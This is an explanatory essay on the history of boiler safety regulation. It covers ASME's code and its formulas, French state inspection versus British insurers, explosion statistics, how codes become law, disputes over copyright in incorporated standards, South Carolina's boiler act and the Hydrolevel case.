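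A larger factor of safety is a weak defense against a hidden crack, because the formula assumes that the plate is sound through its full thickness. According to the New England Historical Society, a label on the Brockton boiler gave the strength of its steel as 60,000 psi. If its seams had an efficiency of about 0.70, which is reasonable for a lap joint with two rows of rivets, the formula gives a bursting pressure of about 440 psi. That is five and a half times the 80 psi at which the boiler exploded, so by calculation it met the factor that ASME later set for new boilers. To fail at 80 psi, the plate must have had less than a tenth of an inch of sound steel left along much of the crack.

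The hydrostatic test has the same limitation. The 1914 code required a test at 1.5 times the working pressure, the ratio Congress had chosen for high-pressure steamboat boilers in 1852. With a safety factor of 5, the boiler in the example would run at 128 psi and be tested at 192 psi. It should hold 642 psi if sound, so a seam could lose two-thirds of its strength and still pass. A test at a much higher pressure would find more cracks but could also damage good boilers.

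### One boiler, from the steel mill to the boiler room

The formula is only one stage in the system that grew up around the code. One example is a new high-pressure boiler for a laundry in South Carolina, which passed its boiler law in 2005.

The steel mill tests the plate, marks it and certifies the results, much as it did in 1914. The boiler's designers use the certified strength in their calculations. They now usually specify welded seams, and because a weld has no rivet holes, its efficiency can reach 1.

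An authorized inspector checks the work while the boiler is still in the maker's shop. The inspector normally works for neither the maker nor the state. *522 CMR*, the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' regulations, defines an authorized inspector as an insurance company employee who holds a state certificate of competency and a commission from the National Board. The National Board says a commission requires training and a long exam.

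The hydrostatic test comes next. It has two stages in the modern ASME text, a copy of which the Wisconsin Legislature has on file. The maker first raises the pressure to the full test level, without having to check closely for leaks. The maker then lowers it to the working pressure and holds it there during a careful examination, with the metal no hotter than 120 °F.

If the boiler passes, the maker stamps it and completes a data report, which records how the boiler was built and what pressure it may carry. South Carolina's act also requires the maker to register the boiler with the National Board, which state and city chief inspectors set up in 1919. Their aim, in the founder's words, was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp." The Board keeps the data report permanently under the boiler's number. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* counts 59 million reports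 since the Board began and estimates that the Board registers 90 percent of the equipment made in North America. The Board sends out about 34,000 copies a year. In 1905 an inspector often had to rely on the owner's word or a label, but an inspector can now learn how an old boiler was built even if its maker closed decades ago.

Once the boiler is running, South Carolina requires an inspection every year. The inspector examines the inside if possible, and the outside while the boiler is under pressure. The state does not pay these inspectors, who mostly work for insurers or for companies that run boilers. The owner files proof of the inspection with the state, which can order repairs and fine violators up to $5,000. The Massachusetts General Court's *Pressure; safety appliances* makes it illegal to run a boiler above the pressure on its inspection certificate.

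The system's weak point comes after the boiler leaves the shop, when checks depend on owners and local officials, and that is where it failed in St. Louis. South Carolina's act would not have helped there, because it exempts all pressure vessels except boilers. Its supporters left the others out to avoid opposition from the businesses that use them.

### Did explosions become rarer?

Boiler codes almost certainly made boilers safer, but the evidence is much thinner than for the steamboat act of 1852. The best figures from before the code come from insurers. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, an 1881 Scientific American article, cites Hartford records showing 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. ASME puts the number of explosions that year at 159 and counts more than 2,000 over the following decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service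 by 1890, and presumably fewer in 1880, so there was on average at least one explosion a year for every 500 boilers.

The National Board recorded 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996, but these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they cover pressure vessels as well as boilers and can include minor breakdowns that hurt nobody. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, describes failures as still fairly common but catastrophic ones as rare, and credits codes and standards for the improvement.

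In the year to June 2005, the National Board registered 153,400 boilers, more than were in service in the country in 1890. If these boilers exploded as often as boilers did in the 1880s, they alone would cause roughly 300 explosions a year, and older boilers would add many more. Nobody could overlook that many explosions. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement in safety, because nearly three-quarters of the newly registered boilers were small, with less than 55 square feet of heating surface, and many would never run at anything close to factory pressures.

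The code's effect on the drop is hard to separate from that of other improvements. Steelmaking was improving before 1914, and the Hartford company noted in the 1890s that newer plate withstood hammering better than early steel had. Welding later replaced riveting, eliminating the overlap where the Brockton crack had been hidden, and X-rays let inspectors see inside the new seams. Automatic controls took over much of the monitoring of the water and the fire, though they introduced new kinds of failure. A boiler explosion in New York in 1962 killed 21 people, and a news report that Templin quotes blamed either the automatic water-level devices or a failure to keep enough water in the boiler. The code itself helped to spread some of these improvements, since makers had to meet its requirements for welds and fittings.

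The evidence for the lap-seam rule comes more from engineering than from statistics. Investigators had examined the cracked plates and understood how flexing made the cracks grow, and the new joint removed the flexing. Because the rule applied only to new boilers, large lap-seam boilers disappeared gradually, so even good national figures might not show a sudden drop like the one on the rivers in 1853.

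States adopted boiler laws at different times over nearly a century, so comparing them could have helped show the laws' effect. Data from South Carolina, the last state to adopt one, might have shown what happened without a law, although many of its boilers probably came from makers who followed the ASME code anyway. But when the National Board began campaigning for a law there in 2003, it found no accident statistics for the state to use as evidence, because without a law nobody had to report accidents.

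## Who inspected boilers: state engineers in France, insurers in Britain

France had national rules for high-pressure boilers 91 years before ASME finished its code. Britain had none for factory boilers until 1902, and for much of the nineteenth century private associations and insurance companies inspected them. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, a background paper for the World Bank's World Development Report 2025, the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz finds that British insurers inspected boilers more thoroughly than French state engineers did, and he credits the insurers with making explosions rarer. The evidence that they inspected more thoroughly is good, but it is harder to prove that they made explosions rarer.

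### Why France could act early

High-pressure boilers reached France in about 1815. In March 1822, after Paris newspapers reported explosions in Britain and the United States, the interior minister banned high-pressure boilers within 70 meters of any home, which in effect kept them out of cities. Fressoz (2014) recounts in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* that the Paris health council refused to apply the ban. Anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by adding weight to its safety valve, so the ban threatened every steam engine in the city. High-pressure engines were also two or three times as efficient as low-pressure ones. The minister gave way and asked the Academy of Sciences for a technical solution.

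France had only about 200 steam engines at the time, and Fressoz says they had not yet caused an accident there. Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament considered the question in 1817. A rule covering all of them would have forced owners to rebuild working equipment, while a rule covering only new boilers would have favored competitors who kept their old ones. British manufacturers also argued that inspection violated their property rights, that any standard would soon be out of date, and that they already had every reason to prevent explosions. In France, the Revolution had abolished the guilds that once policed workmanship, and officials trusted mathematicians to find the best design for a machine.

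The French government, like the British, had trouble regulating an industry that had developed before there were rules for it. In the early 1820s the engineer Antoine Pauwels built a tank for lighting gas in the middle of Paris, ten times the size of the largest in London. Wealthy neighbors hoped that regulation would remove it. But the Academy did not want one law for Pauwels and another for everyone else, so its rules, which the government issued in 1824, set no limit on size and allowed giant tanks in every French city. Officials also removed the precautions that needed constant supervision and kept those that an inspector could check in a single visit.

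### The rules of 1823 and 1828

The *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression*, which Louis XVIII signed on October 29, 1823, covered engines working at more than two atmospheres (about 29 psi). Every boiler had to pass a hydrostatic test at five times its working pressure, compared with the one and a half times that Congress and ASME later chose. Each boiler also needed two safety valves, each large enough to release the steam on its own. The worker tending the fire could reach one valve, while the other sat under a locked grille and the owner kept the key.

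The ordinance also required two fusible plates in the top of the boiler, one melting at 10 °C and the other at 20 °C above the steam temperature at the boiler's stamped pressure. It prohibited anyone from living or working above the boiler room and required a wall at least a meter thick between the boiler and the neighbors.

A plate's maker had to know how hot steam is at each pressure to choose the alloy, and nobody had reliable figures for high pressures. The government asked the Academy to measure steam temperatures at pressures up to 24 atmospheres, and its physicists ran a glass tube 20 meters up the tower of a Paris school for the experiment. The instructions on testing boilers and fitting the plates went out more than 18 months after the ordinance because, according to the *Circulaire, du 19 mai 1825, à MM. les Préfets des départemens*, they had to wait for scientific work of this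 kind.

In 1828 the government added a formula for the thickness of the boiler plate:

t = 0.018 × d × (n - 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimeters, d is the inside diameter in centimeters, and n is the working pressure in atmospheres. The formula subtracts 1 from n because the outside air pushes back with one atmosphere. The extra 3 millimeters allowed for wear, heat and damage from bending the plate. A boiler 75 centimeters across, working at 5 atmospheres, needed plate at least (0.018 × 75 × 4) + 3 = 8.4 millimeters thick, or about a third of an inch. Fressoz believes this was the first equation to define the legal form of a technical object.

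He says the formula had a tenfold safety margin because the plate had to withstand twice the test pressure, which was five times the working pressure. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because in May 1828 the government cut the test for wrought-iron boilers to three times the working pressure. But the formula does imply a margin of about ten. Excluding the extra 3 millimeters, it keeps the hoop stress at about 4,100 psi, a tenth of the strength of fairly weak wrought iron. ASME's formula later allowed 11,000 psi in solid plate of 55,000 psi steel.

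The engineers wanted such a large margin because they could not check everything. Iron varied in quality, and they did not trust the grades under which merchants sold it. They also expected boilers to wear, and wanted an old boiler to still pass its original test. Boilermakers complained about the wasted metal. William Fairbairn, a leading British engineer, thought the quality of the iron mattered more than its thickness, and the association he founded recommended a margin of five.

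### What the state engineers checked

The ordinance put the mining engineers, a corps of state officials, in charge of boilers. They had to visit each one at least once a year, record its condition and call for the removal of any that wear or damage had made dangerous. In practice, Fressoz writes, they looked only at the outside and generally checked that the required devices were there. They could therefore miss that a boiler with both valves, both plates and a water gauge was rusting through from the inside.

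Many boilers lacked the required devices. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin, a district in Alsace, found fusible plates on only four of its 20 boilers. Breaches were so common that judges did not consider a breach enough to convict an owner. The industrial society of Mulhouse, in the same district, refused to apply the rules strictly because it thought the requirement to lock the second valve was dangerous, since nobody could then check whether the valve had stuck. An engineering school's manual of 1830 criticized the rules for giving legal protection to owners who obeyed them, although most accidents came from poor maintenance.

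The government knew that a yearly visit was not enough. In instructions published with the ordinance, it told owners to ask for a new test, without waiting for the engineer, if they had doubts about the tubes that carried water through the fire. This left the most important check to the owners, who would lose money by stopping the engine.

The engineers also investigated explosions, including those of boilers they were supposed to monitor. From 1827 to 1848 they reported on 58 and explained all but four. They blamed workers for about a third and faulty construction or maintenance for the rest, while British inspection bodies in the 1850s blamed workers for one in ten. Neither set of figures is a neutral count of causes. Fressoz suspects that French engineers preferred blaming a drunk or sleeping worker to admitting they had missed a worn boiler. British insurers had the opposite incentive,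 since an owner who expected to take the blame was more likely to buy a policy.

### The British alternative

Recorded boiler explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s to 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s, according to *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Bartrip's 1980 study of why the government did so little about them. Better record-keeping explains part of the rise, but explosions were also becoming more frequent. The only official inquiry was a coroner's inquest, held only if someone had died. Jurors rarely understood boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death.

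In 1854 Fairbairn began recruiting Manchester manufacturers to an association that would inspect its members' boilers. It became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, and he said one of its purposes was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection." Members could get five visits a year from a qualified engineer, along with advice on saving coal. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance because he thought owners who expected compensation would become careless.

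The association invited 635 steam users to join, and 271 had done so by its formal launch in January 1855. It then failed to grow, and in the 1860s it was inspecting fewer than 2,000 boilers. Robert Longridge, its first chief inspector, left in 1858, according to *Manchester Boiler Association* in Grace's Guide. Fressoz says that in 1859 the association's chief engineer, presumably Longridge, joined a London insurer to found the first company to insure against boiler explosions. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers, and it soon had several competitors.

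Price may have been one reason for the insurance company's success. The association originally charged £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and paid nothing if the boiler burst. The insurance company charged 20 shillings a year, 17 for an engineer's inspection and 3 for the insurance. Some customers took out policies for a nominal sum just to get cheap inspections. In 1864 the association gave in and began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

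The insurers' engineers also visited five times a year, and on one of those visits they examined the inside of the boiler. They tracked the progress of corrosion and recommended repairs. The premium depended partly on the boiler's size but mainly on its age. To the insurers, an explosion was usually the end of a long decline that an engineer could follow from visit to visit, while the French rules tried to build in enough metal at the start. (Insurers of AI systems would need some comparable sign of decline to look for.)

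The insurers had no power to shut down a boiler. Charles Thompson, chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company, told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that his company could only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of dangerous boilers that had stayed in use after such a refusal, sometimes with disastrous results. Henry Hiller, who also worked for the company, said most owners were reluctant to stop production for an internal examination. The company then had to drop the policy or settle for inspecting only the outside, as the French engineers did.

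Inspection companies also helped to keep the state out of boiler inspection. In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for compulsory inspection, and directors of one insurer went to London to lobby against it. The sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate. A member of the governing body of Fairbairn's association chaired the committee that then studied the question. The committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. Trade unions wanted the state to certify the workers who tended boilers, but Parliament refused. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 did not make inspection compulsory, but it required owners to report explosions and let the Board of Trade, a government department, investigate them.

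### Did the insurers make boilers safer?

In the 1860s, Fressoz estimates, about 6 boilers in every 10,000 exploded each year in both France and Britain. Among insured British boilers the figure was about 2. Explosions in Britain became less frequent from the 1870s, as more owners bought insurance. For 1882–1892 he gives these yearly rates for four countries:

| Per 10,000 boilers | Germany | France | United Kingdom | United States |
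|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 2.2 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 20 |
| Deaths | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 29 |

A rough calculation shows that insurance could account for the British decline. Hiller estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers had independent inspection in 1870, at most about a fifth of the total. If that fifth exploded at a rate of 2 per 10,000 and the national rate was 6, the rate for the other boilers must have been about 7. By the 1880s about half of British boilers had insurance. If inspection made the newly insured boilers as safe as the earlier ones, and the rest stayed as they were, the national rate would have fallen to about 4.5, compared with 4.9 in the table.

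Inspection may not explain why insured boilers exploded less often. A witness told the 1870 committee that the firms that paid for inspection looked after their boilers anyway. If that fully explained the difference, selling more policies would have moved boilers from the uninsured group to the insured one without preventing any explosions, and the national decline in explosions must have had another cause.

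Deaths from boiler explosions in Britain began to fall in about 1870, when at least four-fifths of boilers still had no independent inspection, so better boilers probably explain much of the early improvement. Bartrip notes that makers began to replace wrought iron with mild steel from 1865, and that drilled rivet holes and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. Makers had also found better ways to strengthen and attach the flat ends of boilers. Bartrip cites a law of 1880 that made it easier for injured workers to claim against their employers, although it came too late to start the decline. Bartrip concludes that private inspection was never effective in controlling explosions, because owners could choose to go without it.

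The national rates are also uncertain because nobody counted British boilers. The 483 explosions recorded in the 1860s average 48 a year. If 80,000 boilers were in use, one of the figures Fressoz gives, the annual rate was 6 per 10,000. But witnesses in 1870 estimated that there were 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, which would lower the rate to between 4.8 and 2.4 per 10,000. If there were 200,000, the average British boiler was almost as safe as an insured one. Unrecorded explosions would raise the rate.

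The inspection bodies' own figures can mislead in the same way. Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, reports that in 1896 one of the 44 explosions the Manchester association had recorded in the past year was in a member's boiler. In the 1860s, the association inspected about 2 percent of British boilers. If that share had not changed by 1896, members' boilers exploded about as often as other boilers.

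Better evidence would come from changing the amount of inspection while keeping the same customers, and American insurers had some experience of this. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from the 1910s, says that inspection steadily reduced claims as a share of premiums, and that spending less on inspections risked a much larger proportional rise in claims. This is an insurer's general statement, not a measured result, but it does not depend on comparing careful owners with careless ones. In 1915 the inspectors recorded 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale, which keeps water away from the metal.

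Inspection probably prevented explosions in Britain, since engineers who went inside boilers several thousand times a year were bound to find some that were about to fail. These figures cannot show how much of the decline inspection caused.

### France drops its formula

By the 1860s French manufacturers were blaming the thickness rule for holding back their industry. Boilermakers told a government inquiry that British rivals could undercut them by 30 to 40 percent, but they attributed this to cheaper materials and larger workshops with better machine tools. Fressoz doubts that the rule slowed the spread of steam power, because coal was expensive in France. He thinks it may even have encouraged a better design. The formula required thicker plate for wider boilers, which favored heating the water inside narrow tubes, as Julien Belleville did in the boilers he developed after 1850. Britain's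 Royal Navy was fitting them to its cruisers in the 1890s.

In January 1865 the French government abolished both the thickness rule and the mining engineers' yearly inspection. The only compulsory devices left were a second safety valve and a water-level indicator, which British boilers generally had already. Manufacturers in Mulhouse set up an inspection association modeled on Manchester's, and similar associations followed elsewhere. In 1880 the government made a yearly inspection compulsory again, this time inside as well as outside, but did not say who had to do it. By the early 1900s associations of steam users were inspecting about 30 percent of France's 100,000 boilers.

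Explosions did not become more common after the rule ended. The rate was about 6 per 10,000 in the 1860s and 4.8 in 1882–1892. This suggests that the formula had become less important than regular maintenance, but it does not show that the rule had been useless. Many thick-walled boilers built under it must have stayed in service for years, and by the 1860s makers knew far more than they had in 1828. The similar French and British rates in the table are also a less direct comparison of state engineers and insurers than they appear, because by then France had adopted much of the British system.

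### Germany and the United States

Germany's explosion rate was less than half of Britain's, which Fressoz does not explain. The two countries may have defined explosions differently.

The United States had the same kind of insurer as Britain, but its explosion rate was four times as high. An inspector from the Hartford Steam Boiler company (HSB) had passed the Brockton boiler. The company grew out of a club of young businessmen who began meeting in 1857 to discuss science, and boiler explosions in particular. HSB's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates the company to 1866, while Fressoz dates it to 1867. Munich Re, HSB's present owner, says that most people at the time thought of explosions as acts of God, and that factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two.

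According to Fressoz, Hartford attracted too few customers to lower the national explosion rate. He attributes the high American rate partly to sawmills, which were scattered through the forests and often ran poor machinery with almost no supervision. Hartford's own records for 1880, as reported in Scientific American, partly support him. Mills that sawed or planed wood had 47 of the year's 170 explosions, more than any other type of business. But without those explosions, the American rate would still have been about 14 per 10,000, nearly three times the British rate.

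Distance probably made inspection harder to sell in America. Fairbairn's association accepted only firms within 35 miles of Manchester, where an engineer could visit several mills in a day. Sending someone to a remote sawmill five times a year would have cost far more than 17 shillings. American owners also had less to fear from the government. British manufacturers paid for inspection partly to keep the state out of their factories, and Parliament repeatedly considered bills that threatened to bring it in. Except on steamboats, American owners faced no national boiler rules and little prospect of any.

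## How private committees write codes and legislatures adopt them

The federal government did little to regulate American boilers outside steamboats, but by 1911 Massachusetts had its own boiler rules and Ohio was drafting a law. If other states did the same, a boiler maker might need a different design for each state. That year ASME formed a committee to write one set of rules, according to ASME's *145 Years and Counting*.

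### Why makers came to want the rules

Many people in the trade opposed the code at first. According to ASME, some makers objected to limits on steam pressure, some engineers found the draft too complicated, and several railroad managers wanted inspection rules different from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest its "propaganda for state control of boiler design." He also accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

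Historians have said little about how this opposition faded. Ferguson (1987), in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, knew of only one history of codes and standards that was critical rather than promotional or ceremonial. But the commercial reasons are fairly easy to reconstruct. A strict rule in one state makes it expensive to sell there. If every state adopts the same rule, it raises all competitors' costs and lets a maker sell one design across the country.

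ASME's stamp was also worth money, because under California's 1916 draft a new boiler with the stamp could run at 20 percent higher pressure than an equally strong one without it.

A uniform code was not enough if each state's inspectors still insisted on approving every boiler themselves. The National Board says its purpose is to keep construction and inspection uniform, so that one authority will accept a boiler that another has passed. In 2005 its advisory committee had seats for insurers, manufacturers, users and organized labor. By then the manufacturers, who had once opposed boiler laws, had spent decades asking South Carolina to pass one, while businesses that used boilers fought it.

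### From a proposal to a code

If a steelmaker wants the boiler code to allow a new alloy, a small project team prepares the proposal under ASME's committee procedures (ASME, 2015). The team usually includes a manager from ASME's staff and a technical expert from the committee, and it may include the person who asked for the change. It circulates drafts for comment and must answer every substantive objection.

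The committee then votes, normally over at least two weeks. Members can approve, disapprove, abstain, or declare a conflict of interest and stay out of the vote. Anyone who does not approve must explain why in writing, and the whole committee sees each objection. If at least two-thirds of the voting members approve, nobody disapproves and the text needs no changes, the proposal goes to public review and to a supervisory board.

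If someone objects, the team tries to satisfy them. It can then send the proposal back to members with the objection and its reply, and members may change their votes. ASME defines consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, so one member can slow a proposal but not veto it. People who still object can appeal to the supervisory board.

Membership rules are meant to stop one industry from controlling a committee. ASME classifies members by the business interest of whoever supports their committee work. On a safety code committee, no class may hold more than a third of the seats unless the other classes and the supervisory board approve. Members vote as individuals, not for their employers. Meetings are open to the public, but only ASME's secretary may record them.

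Rules for balanced membership do not remove the advantage of money. ASME (2010), a guide to an earlier version of the procedures, required every member to have someone to pay for their travel and time. A boiler manufacturer can easily afford to send an engineer to meetings for years, but the owner of a laundry with one boiler and the worker who tends it probably can't.

ASME must reaffirm, revise or withdraw each safety standard at least every five years. The boiler code changes more often, with new editions in July 2021 and July 2023. Between editions, the committees can issue "code cases," which offer alternatives or additions to the existing rules, so a manufacturer with a new alloy may not have to wait for the next edition.

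The International Code Council (ICC), which writes the main American building codes, leaves the final decision to government officials. Its letter to three House committee leaders (International Code Council, 2021) described a three-year cycle in which anyone can propose a change online. A committee of officials, users and producers hears testimony and approves, amends or rejects each proposal. After public comments and a second hearing, only government employees with no financial stake in the outcome can vote in the final online ballot. A builder can vote in committee but not in that ballot, whereas at ASME the manufacturers' engineers on the committee vote on the final text.

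RTCA revises its aircraft software standard much less often, and the DO-178C edition dates from 2011. The FAA can recognize a new edition through an advisory document, without action by a legislature.

### From a code to a law

A code that has passed every ballot is not legally binding until a government adopts it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government generally prefers "voluntary consensus standards," which private bodies develop, to standards it writes for itself. Agencies save money and get the help of engineers they do not employ.

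A legislature may adopt far more text than its members see. Philadelphia adopted the International Building Code, and the 2018 edition of that code refers to standards for steel and aluminum from ASTM International, a private body that writes standards for materials and products. Builders in the city must follow those standards even though the city's law names only the code. The codes published by the International Code Council, including this one, refer to more than 1,500 standards.

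A law usually names a dated edition of a code so that legislators and the people who must follow the law know which text applies. If the law adopted whatever edition was newest, a private committee could change the law by ballot, and a builder could break a rule that no elected official had voted for.

South Carolina's boiler act accepts the "most recent edition" of ASME's code as one way to meet its requirements. Boiler makers can therefore comply by following a new edition, but other ways remain legal.

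A law that adopts a dated edition of a code falls behind unless somebody updates it. ICC told House leaders in 2021 that roughly a third of states were still using its 2009 energy code or had weakened a later edition with amendments. Federal money had helped at first. In 2009 Congress provided $3.1 billion for states that adopted and agreed to enforce that year's energy standards. Only two states met them in September 2009, and nearly a third did by January 2011. But ten states had gone no further by 2021. The grants gave states no reason to adopt the next edition.

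### Who owns a standard that has become law?

Private standards bodies usually own the copyright in their standards, and many fund their work by selling copies. ASTM gets about 70 percent of its revenue this way, according to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026). Once a standard becomes law, people may have to pay to read the rules they must obey. Federal agencies must make sure the standards they adopt are "reasonably available," but this does not necessarily mean free, and state policies vary.

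American courts have disagreed for more than 40 years about whether a model code keeps its copyright after a government adopts it as law. In 2002 the federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states ruled for Peter Veeck, who had posted the building codes of two Texas towns on his website. It held that a model code enters the public domain when it becomes law. Appeals courts in New York and California had ruled in earlier cases that adoption does not end copyright. The California court noted warnings from standards bodies that they could not continue their work without copyright.

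In recent cases, courts have mostly avoided that question by relying on fair use, which permits some copying of works still under copyright. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In 2013 ASTM and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that had posted thousands of standards online. The trial court eventually found fair use for 184 of the 217 standards in dispute, including all those governments had adopted word for word. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that it was fair use to post standards noncommercially in the form adopted into law.

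On April 7, 2026, another appeals court applied similar reasoning to a business. UpCodes, which runs a searchable library of building codes, had posted ten complete ASTM standards without permission. The court refused to order UpCodes to remove them while the case continued. The judges reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about good practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is. ASTM had already updated nine of the ten, so most of the free copies were editions that its customers might no longer want.

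The ruling is preliminary. The most important unknown is how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards that had become law. The judges did not have that figure, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). They also acknowledged that the public could suffer if lost sales stopped ASTM from writing new standards.

Members of Congress have proposed a compromise, the Pro Codes Act. Under the House version, a standards body would keep its copyright in a standard that becomes law if it let people read the text online for free, even if it didn't let them print or download it. The National Fire Protection Association, which already lets people read its codes online, supports the bill. The Association of Research Libraries' *Libraries Oppose the Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes* (2026) argues that it would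 interfere with libraries' efforts to give the public access to the law.

ASME opposes the bill for nearly the opposite reason. In *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri* (2026), the society's general counsel said that ASME pays for new standards by selling and licensing old ones. He said that any local government could cite one of them without ASME's consent, and ASME would then have to give it away or lose the copyright. This objection is fair for a specialized standard that ASME wrote for private industry, but weaker for the boiler code, since legal adoption is one of the main reasons makers need a copy.

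The bill might not achieve what its supporters want. Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), who support it, point out in *IBR and Fair Use* that it does not change fair use, so a company like UpCodes could accept that ASTM owns the copyright and still win on that defense. The Congressional Research Service mentions another possibility, in which a government would pay a set royalty whenever it made a standard into law. This would move some of the cost from buyers of standards to taxpayers.

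### South Carolina's thirty years

A state can take decades to adopt a finished code. By the National Board's count, 27 South Carolina legislators sponsored 20 bills over about 30 years to regulate boilers or other pressure equipment. The first 19 died in committee.

Commercial users of the equipment opposed the bills, especially the rules for pressure vessels, such as tanks that hold compressed gas or hot liquid but have no fire of their own. The users needed only one ally, because the state senate's rules let a single senator block a bill. The boiler industry wrote letters and testified at hearings, but the two sides apparently held no formal meeting until 2004.

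Supporters also had no accident figures to show legislators, because the reporting rules that could have shown the need for a law would have come only with the law itself. (Britain's act of 1882 had avoided this problem by requiring reports without inspections.)

In 2003 boiler companies worried about the condition of South Carolina's equipment asked the National Board for help. The Board published a special issue of its magazine on the state's boilers and sent it to legislators. It stressed that South Carolina was the only state without a boiler law, which caught the attention of some of them. Supporters used Alabama's recently passed law as a model.

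The new bill left out pressure vessels, and no organized group opposed it. It had already passed the senate when a boiler exploded in Columbia on March 30, 2005, and killed its operator, 47-year-old Tommy Jarvis. Governor Mark Sanford had promised voters he would resist excessive regulation and was reportedly considering a veto. Jarvis's family lobbied legislators and called the governor's office. On May 18, about 11 weeks after the bill was introduced, Sanford let it become law without his signature.

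The National Board's director of public affairs attributes the bill's passage to the agreement with the users, and the order of events supports him. The explosion may have prevented a veto, but it happened after the bill had passed the senate, where the earlier bills had failed. Dropping pressure vessels was probably necessary but not sufficient, because one of the earlier bills had also left them out and still failed.

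The final act also made concessions on boilers. For example, it exempted boilers used in manufacturing or to generate electricity, as long as the owner filed an inspection report on time. Much of the state's industry therefore had to prove that its boilers had been inspected, but did not have to meet the act's other requirements.

### A competitor on the committee

Once a code has legal force, interpreting it can be as valuable as writing it. In 1971, two volunteers on an ASME subcommittee used their power of interpretation against a small company called Hydrolevel, as Blackmun (1982) recounts in his opinion for the Supreme Court in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp*.

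Hydrolevel made a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel supply before a boiler runs dry. The ASME code required the fuel to stop when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for decades. Unlike M&M's cutoff, Hydrolevel's had a time delay. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

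John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for the Hartford boiler insurance company. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it so that the answer would be no. Another M&M vice president signed it.

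As usual, ASME's staff sent the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who then answered a question he had helped write. He avoided showing his reply to the rest of the subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial." An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on the society's stationery.

The reply said that a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was poor engineering logic, because a device set to react while the water is still well above the limit can wait a little and still cut off the fuel in time. M&M instructed its sales staff to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

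Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. In May 1972 the subcommittee voted to confirm the intent of the first part of the reply, and James reported its decision to the main boiler committee. The main committee told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. ASME investigated in 1974, after the Wall Street Journal reported on the dispute, and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It did not learn that James had helped write the original question until he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

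Hydrolevel sued M&M's parent company, the Hartford company and ASME under antitrust law. Before the trial, it had sold for salvage value everything it owned except the lawsuit. The two companies settled. ASME argued that it should not be liable for volunteers who had acted for their own employers, but the Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three. The court held that ASME was responsible for the letter because customers had trusted it on the strength of ASME's reputation. The majority reasoned that holding ASME liable only for conduct it had approved would encourage it not to find out what its volunteers were doing. After a second trial on damages, the case settled for $4.75 million.

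ASME's later procedures would make this trick harder. According to ASME's handbook for its nuclear code committees, the full committee must approve any interpretation of a rule's intended meaning, along with a revision of the rule that supports the interpretation, so one chairman can no longer settle such a question by letter. Members can also withdraw from a vote if they have a conflict of interest.

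These safeguards still depend on people disclosing what they have done. In 1972 a full subcommittee voted and did not correct the problem, because its members relied on a chairman who had hidden his part in it. The one-third limit on seats would not have helped either, since the scheme needed only two people in the right posts.

### The home builders' seats

Home builders gained influence over the residential building code through guaranteed committee seats. In 2019 The New York Times' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change* revealed a written agreement between the ICC and the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB). It gave the builders four of the 11 voting seats on each of two committees that approve changes to codes for houses, so they needed only two more votes for a majority.

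ICC and NAHB had signed the agreement in February 2002, when regional codes still predominated. The builders, like the boiler makers before them, wanted one coordinated set of national rules. They also wanted those rules to take account of housing costs. ICC needed builders to accept its new residential code and help get states to adopt it. Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes* describes the deal as a trade of seats for support. ICC extended the agreement to the residential energy code in 2011.

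Critics blame the agreement for slowing progress on energy use. DNV's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights* reports that the 2009 edition of the energy code was 11 percent more efficient than the 2006 edition, and the 2012 edition 37 percent more efficient. The 2015 and 2018 editions gained only about 1 percent each.

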